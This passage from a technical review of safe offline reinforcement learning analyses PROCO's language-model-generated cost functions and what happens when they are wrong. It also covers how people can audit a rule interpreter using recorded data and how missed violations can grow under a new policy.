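PROCO therefore reduced cost by 94%, 79% and 86%. The paper reports safety improvements of "over 400%", a figure that appears to be the drop in cost divided by the limit. The other baselines were also mostly unsafe. Plain imitation of the safe records had an average cost of 4.44, a sequence model called CDT had 7.84, and CCAC, which uses pessimistic cost estimates, had 12.55.

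This safety came with a large loss of reward. With PROCO, FISOR earned almost no reward on the button-pressing tasks, so some of its safety there may come from doing very little. But on the task with a running cheetah robot, it had no violations and its reward was still about halfway up the range in the data.

PROCO was most useful when violations were scarce. When Xue and colleagues restored 10% of the removed violations, FISOR's average cost without PROCO was still about 7. With all of them restored, FISOR was much safer on its own, and adding PROCO made it safer still but reduced its reward somewhat.

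### If the generated cost function is wrong

Xue and colleagues tested cost functions made with less care. With FISOR, average cost rose from 0.60 to 1.51 without the instruction to be conservative, and to 1.45 without the tests on recorded data. Both averages exceeded the limit but were far below the 10.70 of FISOR alone.

These functions were probably imprecise about distances or speeds. Overlooking a whole type of hazard would be worse, because neither the records nor the simulated steps would then contain any cost for it. Xue and colleagues prove that adding PROCO doesn't make the hazard critic less cautious, however inaccurate the simulation is. But they compare it with the same algorithm without PROCO, which learns from safe records that nothing is dangerous, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any caution about a hazard that the function misses.

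The tests on records would catch some of these errors. If a function passes on 100 new violations, a user can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of violations of the same kind. The actual assurance is weaker because the language model revises the function until it passes on the same 100 examples. If there are no violations to test on, the only remaining requirement is that the function flag 10% to 30% of safe records, which a function that flagged water instead of lava could meet.

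PROCO also requires the observation to include whatever the rule refers to, and it doesn't work with camera images. Many of the interpreters described earlier were built for simple grids, where that information is available, but a household robot would usually depend on its camera.

### Checking an interpreter before anything acts

Recorded data lets people find and correct an interpreter's errors before the agent acts. They can run the interpreter on the records, compare its output with their own judgement, correct the labels and train again. Shields, recovery policies and pessimistic estimates don't include such a check by themselves, so the first sign of an interpreter's error may be a violation. The records can also help settle what a rule means. For example, the owner can look at a record of a robot standing two squares from the lava and decide whether that is too close.

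People can find false alarms by reviewing the steps the interpreter flagged, but missed violations are harder to find because they are among the unflagged steps. Suppose a million recorded steps contain 10,000 violations and the interpreter detects 95% of them. If it flags 20,000 steps, the other 980,000 contain 500 missed violations. A person checking those steps at random would need to check about 39,000, on average, to find 20. It would be more efficient to start with moments when the robot stopped suddenly, a motor strained or someone took over the controls.

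The algorithm determines which errors matter most. FOCAL labels a visit 25 if the interpreter flags it and −1 otherwise. If the interpreter flags a harmless square on a random share p of visits, the average label is 25p − (1 − p), which is positive once p exceeds 1/26, or about 4%. A false-alarm rate of 5% is therefore enough to make the square look unsafe. For the same reason, lava still looks unsafe if the interpreter recognises it on only 5% of visits. Reviewers could tolerate many random misses but would have to remove most random false alarms.

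Records without violations can't show whether an interpreter would miss one, because an interpreter that never flags anything makes no errors on such data. People could add pictures or simulated examples of violations, as PROCO does, but only for hazards they have thought of.

An audit of old behaviour may also say little about the new policy, since an interpreter's recall can change as the policy does. Offline learning limits this problem to some extent. Suppose the new policy takes no action in any state more than B times as often as the records do. Then

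rate of missed violations under the new policy ≤ B × rate of missed violations in the records

In the example above, the interpreter misses 500 violations per million steps. With B = 10, it would miss at most 5,000 per million under the new policy, or an average of one per 200-step episode. Chen and colleagues assume such a limit in their analysis of refitted critics, but B may be large. If one recorded episode in 1,000 takes a shortcut across lava that the interpreter misses, and the new policy always takes that shortcut, B is at least about 1,000.

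A guarantee about the records doesn't remove this gap. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) offers a certificate that limits what a training set contains, but states that the certificate doesn't cover the resulting policy's behaviour. When exploration resumes, the agent may try actions that the records don't contain. B is then infinite, and even an interpreter that made no errors on the records could miss a violation on the first new step.
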